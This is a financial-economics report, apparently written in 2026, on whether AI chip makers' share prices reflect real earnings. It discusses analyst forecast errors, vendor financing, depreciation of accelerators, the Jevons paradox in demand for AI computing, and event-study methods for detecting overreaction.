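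### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

Academic economists make a related split that follows dividends, the cash paid to owners, over the whole future instead of one year. In *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors*, Campbell and Shiller (1988) showed that, to a close approximation:

log price − log dividend = constant + (sum of α^s × expected dividend growth) − (sum of α^s × expected return)

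Each sum runs over all future years, starting with s = 0 for the coming year. The weight α is a little below one, so each year counts slightly less than the one before. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, set α at about 0.977 for the US market. The formula follows from the definition of a return and the assumption that prices don't grow faster than dividends for ever.

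An unexpected price move can then come only from cash-flow news, which is a revision of the first sum, or discount-rate news, which is a revision of the second. How long a revision lasts matters as much as its size. If investors require a return one percentage point higher for a single year, the price falls by about 1 per cent. If they require it permanently, the weights add up to about 43 and the price falls by roughly a third.

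When discount-rate news lowers a share price, the shareholder loses now but can expect higher returns later, because investors now require a higher return, whereas a loss from bad cash-flow news is permanent. In principle, later returns could show which kind of news caused a fall, but measuring an average return with any precision takes many years of data.

Vuolteenaho (2002) applied the split to individual companies in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* He estimated how a firm's past returns, profitability and ratio of book value to market value predict its future returns and profits, and used the predictions to measure each kind of news. For a typical share, cash-flow news varied more than twice as much as discount-rate news. Most cash-flow news was specific to one firm, so it cancelled out in a large portfolio, whereas discount-rate news affected many firms at once.

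AI hardware firms probably don't fit that last finding. They depend on the same few hyperscalers, so a change in those customers' plans is cash-flow news for Nvidia, Broadcom and SK Hynix on the same day, and investors can't diversify it away by holding all three. So a simultaneous fall in all chip shares is not good evidence that investors have merely become more cautious. Vuolteenaho's method also estimates investors' expectations from statistical patterns in past decades, which included few periods like this one.

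The academic split between cash-flow news and discount-rate news does not exactly match the split between profit and multiple. Nvidia's multiple may have fallen in 2026 because investors came to see the whole industry as riskier, which would be discount-rate news. It could equally have fallen because of cash-flow news about the years after 2028, which a twelve-month forecast doesn't cover.

### An earnings boom or an earnings bubble

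Optimists point out that profits have risen as fast as prices. In Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (July 2026), Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang describe recent gains as more "earnings-driven" than "valuation-driven". Forward multiples had not risen that year despite the rally. They add that US profit margins have climbed during the AI boom, whereas they fell in the late 1990s, and that rising profits have largely paid for rising investment.

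Four months earlier, John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, had drawn a darker conclusion from the same facts. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, on his measure, the price-earnings ratio of big technology shares peaked at about half its dotcom level and had fallen since around October 2025 to its lowest since the pandemic. If a bubble means stretched valuations, this one had burst, but Higgins thought another "may be in the earnings themselves", a kind he called rare.

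A low price-earnings multiple doesn't prove that a share is fairly priced. Suppose a firm earns $2 a share in a normal year and a fair multiple is 20, so a share is worth $40. In a valuation bubble, investors pay $100 for a share that earns $2, and the multiple of 50 is visibly high. In an earnings bubble, the firm temporarily earns $5 a share, investors apply the ordinary multiple of 20, and the share again costs $100. The share is overpriced by $60 in both cases, but the multiple looks normal in the second.

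Higgins said that AI profits could fall if demand for AI disappointed or the economy weakened. Disappointing demand would make it harder for technology companies to justify their capital expenditure, estimated at $539 billion for 2026. He considered a weak economy the greater risk, because it would hurt AI companies' earnings even if demand for AI held up. Demand had not disappointed by November, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 70 per cent higher than in the quarter Higgins examined.

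Despite their headline finding, Wilson and Chang warn that the risk of an earnings bubble may be growing, because the investment boom itself generates much of the profit that justifies share prices. AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, up from a gain of $19 trillion seven months earlier. The bank's baseline estimate of the present value of the extra profits that AI will bring to US companies is about $9 trillion. Hyperscalers' large businesses outside AI explain part of the gap, and higher assumptions about productivity or adoption close more of it. But Wilson and Chang find that the assumptions needed are becoming steadily more optimistic, and they are most doubtful that suppliers' profits will last beyond the next two or three years.

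### Forecasts for Nvidia were too low

Analysts' record on Nvidia gives little reason to think their forecasts are inflated. In May 2023 they expected revenue of about $7.2 billion for the quarter to July. Nvidia forecast $11 billion and then took in $13.5 billion, almost twice the analysts' figure. *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* (ABC News) reported that the company beat expectations again in November 2024, when data-centre revenue had more than doubled to $30.8 billion. For the quarter to October 2025, analysts surveyed by Zacks Investment Research expected $54.7 billion and Nvidia reported $57.0 billion. A year later the estimate was $109.1 billion and the result was $115.8 billion (Mark, 2026, *Nvidia crushes earnings estimates*).

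The gap between Nvidia's results and analysts' forecasts shrank from nearly 90 per cent in 2023 to about 4 and then 6 per cent. Small gaps mean little, because analysts set their quarterly estimates after the company publishes its own forecast, and managers have good reason to publish one they can beat. The large gap in 2023 is evidence that experts underestimated AI demand. Long-range forecasts were also too low. Nvidia's revenue this fiscal year is on course to far exceed the figure for 2033 in Damodaran's central case of 2023.

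But anyone who looks up past forecasts for Nvidia has picked the company because it succeeded. A fair test of forecasters has to include the firms that disappointed.

### Forecasts for the whole market were too high

Lamont runs that test for the S&P 500. He calculates that since 1985 analysts' forecasts of profit growth over the following three to five years have averaged 13 per cent a year, while actual growth was about 7 per cent. In early May 2026 their long-term forecast reached 20.2 per cent, above the dotcom bubble's peak of 18.6 per cent.

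If analysts forecast profit growth of 13 per cent a year and profits grow by 7 per cent a year, profits after five years are 24 per cent below the forecast. If the forecast is 20.2 per cent a year, they are 44 per cent below it, although they have still grown by 40 per cent. An investor who paid a multiple that was fair for the forecast would have paid far too much.

Lamont acknowledges that few analysts have published long-term forecasts in recent years, so a handful of them now influence the average. He also recalls thinking in 2016 that Tesla was absurdly overvalued, but its profits then grew enough over five years to justify the price. He accepts that prices in 2026 could turn out to be justified in the same way, though he thinks the year looks more like 1999.

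The gap between his averages of 13 and 7 would not affect share prices if investors knew about it and discounted the forecasts accordingly. Bordalo and colleagues tested whether investors do this. They averaged analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth for S&P 500 firms from December 1981 onwards, weighting each firm by market value. They then calculated what the index would have been worth each month if investors had believed the forecasts and always required the same return.

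The yearly changes in this artificial index had a standard deviation of 14.6 per cent, against 14.8 per cent for the real index and only 0.7 per cent for an index built from the dividends that companies later paid. Changing beliefs about profits can therefore account for the size of market swings without any change in the discount rate.

Those beliefs predict returns, which they would not do if they were volatile but correct on average. The long-term forecast alone explained 25 per cent of the variation in returns over the following five years, with higher forecasts followed by lower returns. Forecasts for the next year explained only 3 per cent, and higher forecasts went with higher returns.

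The researchers then looked for the cause. When analysts had raised their long-term forecast during the past year, profits afterwards tended to fall short of it. This means analysts had overreacted, since the errors would not be predictable from the revisions if the revisions had been sensible. In the researchers' model, good news makes investors too optimistic, in proportion to the news. The excess optimism pushes up the price, then fades gradually as profits disappoint. Five-year returns were lower by about 0.13 in log terms after a rise in the forecast that was large by historical standards, and by about 0.17 when the forecast had been high the year before.

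High growth forecasts could predict low returns without anybody making a mistake if analysts were inferring the forecasts from share prices. Low required returns would then raise prices, and so raise forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. Adding standard measures of required returns to the calculation left the forecast's predictive power almost unchanged, and revisions to the forecast followed past profit growth much more closely than past share returns.

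The return calculations use 409 months of data, but those 34 years contain only about seven separate five-year periods, and one of them is the dotcom crash. The researchers adjust their margins of error for the overlap between periods, but this doesn't add independent evidence. The May 2026 forecast is also higher than any value in their sample, so applying their result to it requires extrapolating beyond the data.

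Their finding is about the whole market, but it changes how to read Nvidia's run of good results. When a company beats its quarterly forecasts for three years, analysts have good reason to raise their long-term ones. In the past, upward revisions to long-term forecasts have preceded disappointment, so success in the next quarter is weak evidence about earnings in 2030.

Lamont leaves open whether forecasts drive prices or prices drive forecasts. In Korea, analysts may have raised their estimates on good news about memory chips and so pushed prices up, or they may have raised them because prices had already risen. Acadian's *Quick Take* (2026) finds that changes in expected profit growth explained an unusually large part of the differences between shares' six-month returns up to June. This shows that investors were distinguishing between companies, but it is consistent with either direction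 of causation.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Every earnings forecast starts from current profits, which can also be misleading. The most common complaint is that chip makers fund their own sales. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's accelerators. Part of Nvidia's money could therefore come back to it as revenue, while its accounts record the outlay as an investment rather than a cost.

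Such a deal overstates demand only if the customer would otherwise have bought less. A bad example comes from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent money to young companies that bought its products, and many of them failed without repaying. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025, saying that it did not rely on such arrangements to grow its revenue and that customers took 53 days on average to pay, about the same as in the past.

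The payment figure is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia sells on easy credit, but it doesn't cover customers that pay promptly with money that Nvidia or others have invested in them. A better defence is that the $10 billion, spread over several years, was less than a fifth of one quarter's revenue at the time. Customers' borrowing has become the larger issue. Landoni and Wang cite a Financial Times figure of $466 billion for AI-related corporate bonds and loans by October 2026, against $101 billion in 2025. This borrowing makes Nvidia's sales depend on lenders' confidence, even where Nvidia lends nothing.

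Stakes in customers also affect reported profit directly, because US accounting rules require companies to count gains on shares they own as profit, even if they have not sold the shares. In Acadian's *Waiter, there's a P in my E* (2026), Lamont gives the example of Amazon, whose profit of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation had roughly doubled in February. Lamont cites a calculation that such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia added $69 billion to the profits of S&P 500 companies that quarter. Without them, profits would have grown by about 16 per cent over the year instead of 28.

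When AI companies' valuations rise, the companies that own shares in them report higher profits, which can seem to justify higher share prices. Lamont earlier wrote that he saw no sign of circular deals distorting earnings, but he now says that he does. Careful investors can subtract investment gains from profits, since companies disclose them. Nvidia's operating income excludes these gains, so it is a safer figure than net income. Nvidia reported that operating income rose by 22 per cent between the quarters to July and October 2026, while net income rose by 9 per cent. A large investment gain in the earlier quarter would explain the difference. Operating income has more than doubled in a year, so the growth in Nvidia's profits doesn't depend on its investments.

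The US Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and news reports have not established which issues it covers. They do mention that Nvidia now lists its sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address. This removed Singapore from the published figures after sales booked there had reached $104 billion. The change affects where sales appear to go, not their total. The regulator declined to comment and Nvidia did not respond to reporters. Investors reacted to the news, and Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent on the day of the report.

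### How long a chip lasts

When a hyperscaler buys accelerators, it spreads their price as a cost over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. A company that spends $12 billion on accelerators records a cost of $2 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, or $4 billion a year if it assumes three. Total profit over the accelerators' life is the same either way, but the longer assumption makes profit look higher in the early years.

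Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the big buyers overestimate how long their hardware will last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies disagree about the right lifespan. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development. That month Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, which cut its depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion.

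Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that accelerators sold six years earlier were still running at full capacity. But a chip can run at full capacity and still earn little if newer chips have driven down the price of computing. The shortage of accelerators also keeps old ones in use, so they may earn less rent once supply catches up.

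The amounts involved have grown since Burry wrote. The four largest hyperscalers planned about $732.5 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Landoni and Wang, far above January's forecasts. If half of that goes on chips and servers, that single year's purchases would add $61 billion of depreciation a year over a six-year life, or $122 billion a year over a three-year life. Each later year's purchases would add more. Depreciation also continues after spending slows, so the annual expense from a building boom is highest once the boom is over.

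Estimates of the revenue needed to justify this spending vary widely. Landoni and Wang scale up a calculation by the investor Harris Kupperman and get $879 billion a year. The calculation assumes an average life of ten years for buildings and chips together, a gross margin of 25 per cent and a required return of 20 per cent. With figures from Boston Consulting Group, it gives $261 billion. Most of the difference comes from the margin and the required return, so the life of the chips is one of several uncertain inputs.

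Customers' depreciation of chips doesn't affect the revenue Nvidia records when it sells them, but a short chip life could raise or lower its future sales. If chips wear out or become obsolete in three years rather than six, customers must replace them twice as often, which helps Nvidia for as long as they can afford it. But AI services also become more expensive to provide, so fewer of them cover their costs, which could reduce demand for chips.

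### Scarcity prices

A shortage raises profits faster than sales, because the seller's costs stay the same. A memory maker that sells chips for 100 and spends 70 to make them earns 30. If a shortage lifts the price to 150, it earns 80, so a 50 per cent rise in price raises profit by 167 per cent. If the price returns to 100, the extra profit disappears, even if the maker sells just as many chips. Analysts who based their forecasts on a profit of 80 will then have forecast too much, even if they were right about demand for AI.

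Scarcity that raises memory makers' profits also raises costs for the firms that buy from them. Nvidia, one of those buyers, expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer. Higher memory prices may be part of the reason, though new products also tend to start with lower margins. On quarterly revenue of $130 billion, each percentage point of margin is worth $1.3 billion.

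Memory makers reply that AI has made their business steadier. They agree on volumes and prices for high-bandwidth memory with customers in advance, and SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Such contracts make the next year's profits easier to predict than in earlier cycles. But they don't cover the years when the factories all three makers are now building will start producing, and most of a share's value depends on profits in those years.

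## When AI gets cheaper to run, do chip makers sell less?

The profits of AI hardware firms later this decade depend on how much computing each piece of AI work will need, and engineers keep lowering that amount. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, published in July 2026, that it had made its GPT-5.6 models cheaper to run and was cutting the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80 per cent. If the same work needed a fifth of the computing, chip makers' sales would fall to a fifth only if customers asked for no more work than before.

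### From cheaper tasks to chip demand

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Call it e, and suppose it is the same at every price. Now let efficiency rise by a factor of k, so that a task needs only 1/k of the computing it needed before. If computing is the only cost and sellers pass on the whole saving, the price of a task also falls to 1/k, and customers buy k^e times as many tasks. Total computing is the number of tasks times the computing each one needs, so it changes by:

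k^e × (1/k) = k^(e − 1)

The table applies this to a tenfold gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity e | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 times as many | falls to 0.32 of its old level |
| 1 | 10 times as many | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as many | rises to 3.16 times its old level |

Whether customers use more or less computing when AI gets cheaper to run depends on whether the elasticity of demand, e, is above or below one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same threshold by looking at spending. When competition keeps the price of AI equal to the cost of running it, a fall in that cost raises customers' total spending only if the elasticity exceeds one. If the price of an hour of computing has not changed, higher spending means that customers are using more computing.

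### Jevons and coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons made the case for a high elasticity. He observed that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption, because cheaper power made coal worth using in new places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and they use "rebound" for the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold efficiency gain would save 90 per cent of the computing if usage stayed the same, but extra use reduces the saving to 68 per cent, a rebound of about a quarter. The Jevons paradox occurs when the rebound exceeds 100 per cent.

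*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the paradox in AI. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they tend to do better the longer they work. The paper argues that demand for this work has no natural saturation point, so users will spend every saving on longer reasoning. But a better answer has limited value to the person paying for it. Customers may want ten times as much reasoning about a drug design and no more about a routine email.

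The derivation also assumes that computing is the only cost of a task. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's idea to the use of AI for checking work, warns against treating the paradox as a law because organisations respond to the whole cost of a usable result, including the cost of fitting AI into their work and reviewing what it produces. Suppose computing is half the cost of a task and human review the other half. A tenfold gain in computing efficiency then lowers the total cost by only 45 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only about 2.5 times as many tasks, and their use of computing falls by about three-quarters.

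Sellers may also keep part of the saving. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the price of Sol, the most powerful version, did not change. If a model becomes ten times cheaper to run and its seller only halves the price, customers with a price elasticity of 1.5 buy 2.8 times as many tasks, and total computing again falls by nearly three-quarters. How much of a saving reaches customers depends on competition, and Axios reports that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices at the time.

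### Price and margin can fall before sales do

Buyers could previously get as much computing as they wanted at an unchanged price, but not in 2026. In *There’s not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expected demand to exceed the company's capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

Suppose customers want 150 accelerators at the current price and the maker can supply 100. If an efficiency gain reduces demand to 120, the maker still sells 100 at the same price, and the only change is a shorter queue. Full order books during a shortage are therefore poor evidence that the elasticity is above one.

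Prices adjust faster in the rental market, where cloud companies charge for accelerators by the hour. Suppose efficiency doubles, the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and nobody can add machines this year. The existing machines can now do twice as many tasks, but customers will buy twice as many only if the price per task falls to a quarter. An hour of computing then earns half as much, because it completes twice as many tasks at a quarter of the price. In general, when the number of machines is fixed and efficiency rises by a factor of k, the hourly price of computing is multiplied by k^((e − 1)/e), where e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, doubling efficiency would raise the hourly price by 26 per cent.

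If the hourly price had stayed the same and supply had adjusted, computing in use would have fallen by only 29 per cent. When supply is fixed, what would have been a moderate fall in volume becomes a larger fall in price. The lower price hurts cloud companies first, especially the smaller ones that borrowed to build data centres. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports Morgan Stanley's warning that up to $300 billion of these companies' bonds could be vulnerable if the prices of AI services fall. Chip makers suffer later, when cloud companies offer less for new accelerators.

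A fall in price hurts a chip maker's profit more than the same percentage fall in volume. If a chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, roughly Nvidia's proportions, a 20 per cent fall in volume cuts gross profit by 20 per cent, while a 20 per cent fall in price cuts it by 27 per cent. If a memory chip sells for 100 and costs 70 to make, the same fall in price cuts gross profit by two-thirds. Investors who watch only the number of chips sold will therefore be late to notice a fall in demand.

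### Training and running models

The elasticity rule fits running models, where each answer uses some computing and customers pay by the answer or by the amount of text. But a developer pays for training once, before the first sale, so cheaper training does not directly lower the cost of serving one more customer.

DeepSeek's news in January 2025 concerned both. Taboga puts the computing cost of training its base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, against outside estimates of $79 million to $192 million for three large American models. A developer that learns to train the same model for a tenth of the cost can save the difference or spend the old budget on a much better model. If developers keep their training budgets fixed in dollars and hardware prices stay the same, they buy as much hardware as before, which is also what happens when the elasticity is one.

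Better models earn more because customers value quality as well as price. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each potential customer buys only if a model reaches some minimum quality, so a better model can sell to more people at a higher price. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. A developer that keeps its savings on training as profit is therefore likely to lose customers to one that reinvests them.

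The same finding can also imply lower chip demand. If cheaper training lets more rivals catch up sooner, developers have less time to recover the cost of each new model, and investors may become less willing to pay for large training runs. Which effect is stronger depends on how long investors will keep financing this competition.

### Accelerators and memory

Some efficiency gains save one kind of hardware but not another. While a model answers, it keeps intermediate results about the text so far in memory, in what is called the KV cache. Google's TurboQuant of March 2026 saves memory by shrinking this cache. Methods that activate only part of a model for each piece of text mostly save calculation, which accelerators do.

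Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory makes up 30 per cent of the hardware cost of a task and accelerators the other 70, and that a new method cuts the memory needed to a quarter. The cost of a task falls to 77.5 per cent of its old level. If the price elasticity of demand for tasks is one, customers buy 29 per cent more of them, so demand for accelerators rises by 29 per cent while demand for memory falls by 68 per cent. Demand for memory would fall unless the elasticity were at least about 5.4. An efficiency gain that helps Nvidia can therefore hurt SK Hynix, even if the Jevons paradox holds for AI as a whole.

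Two facts weaken this result. Accelerators come with a fixed amount of high-bandwidth memory, so buyers cannot immediately order less of it, and they may use the spare room for longer documents or larger models. Memory also often limits how many users one accelerator can serve. In that case, saving memory lets the whole machine serve more users, which works like a general rise in efficiency for both kinds of hardware.

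### What the measurements show

To estimate an elasticity, researchers need prices that differ for reasons unrelated to quality, because better models cost more and also attract more use. Demirer and colleagues found such differences among open models, which anyone can run. Several companies sell access to the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices. The researchers compared daily sales across 32,539 observations, each covering one model from one company on one day. They measured sales in tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that companies charge for.

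A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing prices only within the same model raised it to 1.08, and allowing for lasting differences between sellers gave 1.11. The standard error of the last figure is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5. A tenfold gain in efficiency would halve demand for computing at the bottom of that range and triple it at the top.

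Even 1.11 is probably too high for the whole market. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers of the same model, which doesn't add to total use. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers, so part of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the evidence goes against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because firms take time to decide where to use AI.

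Zhang and colleagues compared different models instead of different sellers. Among models of similar capability on OpenRouter, they estimate an elasticity of about 0.7, but they warn that expensive models may have advantages that test scores miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, because a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price and selling fewer tokens. Like the first study, this one measures how customers choose between products, not how much AI they buy in total.

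Larger price cuts were followed by larger increases in use. In summer 2026 OpenAI offered a temporary 50 per cent discount on Luna and Terra through OpenRouter. Combined with cuts to their list prices, this lowered the price of Luna by 90 per cent and of Terra by 60 per cent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, compared with 11 per cent for Sol, which had no discount at that point. Taking Sol's growth as the trend gives price elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

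About three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. This doesn't show how much of the extra use was new, because any model that gains share takes it from others. OpenRouter also reports that total use of most other developers' models rose slightly during the discount, so some of the extra demand was probably new. The low price wasn't the only thing attracting customers, because the price doubled when the 50 per cent discount ended, yet daily use of the two models over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the discount.

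Spending data from businesses are less encouraging for chip makers. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the average price its American customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Customers would have had to buy 69 per cent more tokens to keep their spending level. Volume did grow, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, doubted that it would grow enough. Monthly AI spending per employee at the heaviest 1 per cent of users fell by 9.7 per cent in August, though summer holidays may explain part of that.

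How a falling token price affects chip makers depends on why it is falling. Kharazian told Roytburg that the fall reflected both price cuts by developers and customers switching to simpler models. If developers cut prices by accepting lower margins, each token still needs as much computing as before, whereas a switch to smaller models reduces the computing needed per token.

Older evidence from cloud computing is just as divided. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists one elasticity estimate of 1.2, for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and newer estimates mostly from 0.5 to 0.94. It would be natural for elasticity to start high in a young market and then fall, since the most valuable new uses appear first, but the studies' methods differ too much to establish a trend.

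### A hundredfold rise in tokens

Optimists usually answer these estimates by pointing to what happened after DeepSeek. Taboga gives the following weekly traffic on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens. The middle column covers closed models, which their developers don't publish, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US developers | Their share |
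|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total traffic grew 109-fold in eighteen months, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026. Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice".

OpenRouter is a single, atypical marketplace. Zhang and colleagues note that its customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models, and that it excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. Some of its growth may come from customers who moved there from elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues find that its traffic grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products, so the surge was not limited to OpenRouter.

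Token counts are also only a rough measure of computing. Much of the growth after January 2026 came from models other than the four American developers' closed ones, and a small model can process a token with a small fraction of the computing a large model uses. Computing demand therefore probably grew by much less than 109-fold.

At the measured elasticities, falling prices cannot explain growth on this scale. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, or 84 per cent over eighteen months. With an elasticity of 1.11, that would multiply use by about seven. Something other than price must account for the remaining factor of fifteen, unless the long-run elasticity is about 2.6, far higher than the short-run one.

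Reasoning models, which write long passages of working before each answer, also spread in those eighteen months. So did agents, AI systems that carry out a job in many steps and call a model at each one. Both raise the number of tokens per task even if prices stay the same. Investors and lenders also supplied far more money for data centres, and some of that money reached chip makers before the data centres had earned anything. Nvidia's revenue could therefore have grown quickly even if the elasticity was below one.

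Cheaper tokens don't necessarily mean cheaper tasks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That is slower than the estimate by Zhang and colleagues, who weight models by how much customers use them and cover a longer period. Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. He has not shown that tasks stayed expensive, because his task data are thin and he had to apply token counts from summer 2026 to earlier months. But if tokens per task rise as fast as the price per token falls, customers save nothing on each task, and the growth in tokens is not evidence of a Jevons effect.

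Not all of these causes are separate from price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that lower costs made some agents affordable, and that their growth then gave engineers reason to find further savings. An agent that makes 200 calls to a model is practical at a cent per call and much less so at a dollar. If so, short-run estimates miss most of the effect, because they measure how existing users respond within days, not what people build over the following years. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* provides some evidence for this. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model released the same month, mostly replaced its predecessor. Both comparisons assume that nothing else changed in those weeks.

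Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's release to measure how customers respond to a sudden drop in price. The attempt failed because rival models' posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after the release. When they applied the same method to 26 different eight-week periods, the results were all similar, so it was measuring the usual difference in use between expensive and cheap models rather than anything specific to DeepSeek.

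Long-range forecasts also depend on how quickly demand rises with income. In the simulations of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), changing the price elasticity moved AI's electricity use by no more than 5 per cent in either direction, whereas assuming that demand rises faster with income increased it by about 150 per cent by mid-century. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why demand for chips can rise sharply even when efficiency gains alone would reduce it.

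Only unexpected efficiency gains matter for share prices. Costs had been falling steeply for years before DeepSeek, and a sensible forecast of chip sales already allowed for further falls. If efficiency turns out to be permanently twice as high as investors had assumed, demand for computing will be 19 per cent lower than forecast with an elasticity of 0.7, and 8 per cent higher with an elasticity of 1.11. If margins and later growth don't change, the value of a mature chip maker moves by the same percentages. Nvidia's 17 per cent fall in January 2025 is close to the fall implied by the lower elasticity, whereas the higher one would have justified a rise.

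## How can an overreaction be told from a justified change in price?

Some estimates of the price elasticity of demand are above one and others are below, so they cannot be used to determine whether investors sold too many chip shares on a given day. An overreaction is a price move larger than the news justified, but nobody can observe the justified move directly. Economists instead measure how unusual the move was and then look for signs of a mistake, such as a later reversal.

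### Measuring the move

The measuring tool is the event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Choose an event window, meaning the days on which the news could have affected the price. Most researchers include the day after the announcement, because companies often publish after the exchange closes.
2. Take an earlier period, such as the previous 120 trading days, and use it to fit a model of the share's normal returns. The most common is the market model, in which normal return = α + β × market return. Here α is the share's average daily drift, and β is the number of percentage points it usually moves when the market moves by one.
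3. Subtract the normal return from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and over several days the differences add up to a cumulative abnormal return.
4. Compare the result with the size of the share's ordinary unexplained movements. If it is more than about two standard deviations from zero, chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty.

Suppose a chip share falls 10 per cent on a day when the market falls 2 per cent, with α at 0.1 per cent and β at 1.8. Its normal return is −3.5 per cent, so its abnormal return is −6.5 per cent. If unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, the abnormal return is 2.6 standard deviations below zero, which is statistically significant. The same 6.5 points built up over five days would not be significant, because the standard deviation over five days is 5.6 per cent.

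MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. He calls an announcement good news if profit beat the average analyst forecast by more than 2.5 per cent. The average abnormal return was 0.97 per cent on the day of good news, with a standard error of 0.10, and −0.68 per cent on the day of bad news. In the twenty days before good news, the shares had already gained about 1 per cent relative to the market, so investors had learned or guessed part of the news in advance, and a narrow window would have missed about half of the effect.

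MacKinlay trusts event studies because prices in a rational market reflect an event at once. An event study therefore measures what investors thought the news was worth, and they may have been wrong.

### Other news in the window

An event study attributes the whole abnormal return in the window to the event. If a chip maker's customer cuts its spending plans on the day a cheaper AI model appears, the abnormal return combines the effects of both, and no calculation on that one share can separate them. With many events, researchers can drop those that overlap with other news. They can also shorten the window, but this works only if they know when the news reached investors. DeepSeek released R1 a week before most of the price fall, so the estimated effect depends largely on which date is chosen.

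*Do US Stock Markets Typically Overreact to Corporate News Stories?* examined 245,429 Wall Street Journal stories from 1973 to 2001. On average, abnormal returns before and after publication had opposite signs, which suggests overreaction. But prices also kept moving in the same direction for many days after publication, so even with a sample this large, a researcher could find either pattern depending on the period over which returns are measured.

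AI hardware firms are also now so large that they move the benchmark. If they make up a fifth of the index and all fall 10 per cent, the index falls 2 per cent even if no other share moves. Under the market model, 3.6 percentage points of the fall in the example above would then count as normal, although the event caused all of it. A benchmark that leaves out AI shares avoids this.

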